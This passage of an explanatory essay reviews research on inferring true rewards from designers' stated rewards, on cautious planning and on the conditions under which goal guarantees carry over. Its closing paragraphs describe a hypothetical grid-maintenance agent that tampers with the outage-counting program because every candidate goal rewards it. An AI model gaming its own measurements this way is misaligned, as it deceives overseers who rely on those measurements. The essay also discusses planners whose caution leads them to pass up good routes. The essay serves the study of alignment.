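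The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the maps they had in mind. The probability of a stated reward w̃, given a true reward w, is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the average true reward that a robot following w̃ would earn on those maps and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. If those maps have no lava, a true reward that heavily penalizes lava and an otherwise identical one that ignores it make the stated reward equally likely, so the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

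The robot then samples possible true rewards and plans for the worst sampled value in each square of the map. Suppose a shortcut crosses two lava squares and saves six steps, each with a 1-point penalty. A robot that reads the stated reward literally assigns lava a value of zero and takes the shortcut. If the sampled values for lava range from −10 to +10, the cautious robot counts the two squares as −20 and goes around, because that loss outweighs the 6 points saved. This applies the earlier max-min rule to rewards instead of labels.

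In simulations, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it could directly sense each type of ground. In a second test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed. It did worse when the designer's reward was based on a classifier that first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer which rewards on the raw sensor readings would explain behaviour planned on the classifier's output, and how uncertain those rewards were.

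The worst case also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which route is best on average, but it can change which route has the best worst case. If staying put is worth zero under every candidate reward, an uncertain robot tries to do that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero at the average of what the robot would have encountered in training.

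In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as lava if the designer had mentioned neither. They expect a better method to depend on asking the designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann and colleagues, 2018) asks the designer which of several rewards works best.

Later tests give mixed support for caution. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined questions about the goal with cautious planning on small simulated maps. The cautious planner's rewards were more predictable than an ordinary planner's, but much lower while the goal was unclear. The cautious planner caught up only when the robot was almost certain of the true reward. Liampas calls its tendency to ignore good, fairly safe routes "blindness to success". The simulations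 included no disasters for caution to prevent, so they show its drawbacks better than its benefits.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan tested the inference with people in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). Participants adjusted a reward separately for each of several environments, and the method combined the results. This took 51.4% less time than finding one reward that worked in all of them, and the shortfall from the best possible reward in new environments was 69.8% smaller. But Ratner and colleagues planned for the average of the possible rewards, so their result is not evidence that caution helps.

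### Conditions for transfer

The theorems about labels also apply to goals, but only if certain things are true of the goals, the people and the setting.

The intended goal has to be among the candidates. El-Yaniv and Wiener's proof depends on this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method does too, since a robot that saw each type of ground only as a colour code would probably have no candidate reward close to the true one. For a request about a bowl, a program can list everything on the counter and add an option for anything else, although the chatbot tests showed that a system easily mistakes an unlisted request for a listed one. For a learned goal, the developer can't use calibration data to check the list, since the wrong candidates may fit all of it, so this is probably the condition most likely to fail without anyone noticing.

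Somebody also has to be able to say what the person meant. That is easy in CoinRun, where a person compares two pictures. Participants in Ratner and colleagues' studies didn't need to know their own wishes, because the experimenters showed them the route their reward should produce. Liampas's simulated answers came from a program with access to the true reward, and Liampas points out that a real person doesn't know it. People can usually recognise the right bowl when they see it. They are much less reliable at judging results that take years to appear, and a calibration set can't contain those results before they happen.

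The calibration cases have to resemble the cases in use, particularly in the features on which the candidate goals disagree. The original CoinRun levels varied in many ways, but never in the position of the coin. Developers can sometimes search for the missing variation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against a program that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In one maze game, this let agents learn the right goal when only 1% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one, instead of 10%. One version worked without any such levels to start with, as long as the program could create them by editing other levels.

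That search needs a simulator and a reward that is reliable on the unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases. It also needs a good estimate of the best possible score. With a poor estimate, one of the search methods did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. A developer with a good simulator can therefore partly meet this condition, but the maker of a household robot would have to guess which differences between homes matter.

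The guarantees count errors without regard to their size, so the harm from a single error must be limited. A developer can often set this limit without statistics. If an agent can transfer at most $50 at a time and 1% of its transfers are wrong, the average loss is at most 50 cents per transfer. This is probably the easiest condition to meet, though it makes the system less useful.

Finally, the system must not steer itself into unfamiliar cases. The CoinRun agent's wrong goal led it past the coin to the right-hand wall, a situation that never occurred in training, and it started asking for help only there. An agent that searches for the highest reward makes this self-caused shift worse, because it favors places where it overestimates the reward, as with the lava that looked like the target. The condition is reasonable for a robot that chooses one bowl and stops, but much less so for an agent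 that plans many steps ahead.

### Bounded tasks and open-ended goals

The case for transfer is strongest when a task is small enough to meet all of these conditions. For example, a person asks a robot for a bowl, the options are on the counter, the result is visible within seconds, and a fixed rule forbids the robot from putting metal in the microwave. The developer collects new answers and recalibrates every month. What the person meant can then be treated as a label, because the proofs don't depend on what a label stands for.

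Goals even have an advantage over ordinary labels, because one answer about the coin settled the choice between two goals for every level, while the correct label for one photograph gives little information about the next. If a person's wishes in some area come down to a few stable goals, a robot that asks early could learn them with very few questions. Armstrong and colleagues say that their algorithm could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralization. A single game is weak support for that claim, though they describe it as only a start.

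*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest argument against extending any of this to open-ended goals. It proves that when a designer has complex preferences about outcomes and an agent pursues a simpler, fixed objective, then under certain conditions almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Random behaviour is harmless under the same conditions, since a robot that has learned nothing, for example, falls over. The danger comes from competence, so an agent that confidently misreads its goal becomes more dangerous as it improves.

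A message of k bits can't convey more than k bits about the designer's preferences, and Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective would need an impractically large number of bits. A set of 400 calibration answers with five options each carries at most about 930 bits. A language model has also learned a great deal about people from its training text, but Marklund and colleagues claim that their results cover objectives learned from data too.

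They also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. That fits the case for bounded tasks quite well, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

An agent that keeps several candidate goals and asks when they disagree isn't pursuing one fixed objective, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. But the same problem can arise if all the candidates share a flaw. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests. Suppose a cautious version keeps 100 candidate goals that differ only in how they weight these two measures. Tampering with the program that counts outages would score well under all 100, so the agent would do it without asking. Another 400 calibration cases from ordinary days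 on the grid wouldn't rule out any of the candidates, because none of those cases would involve tampering.
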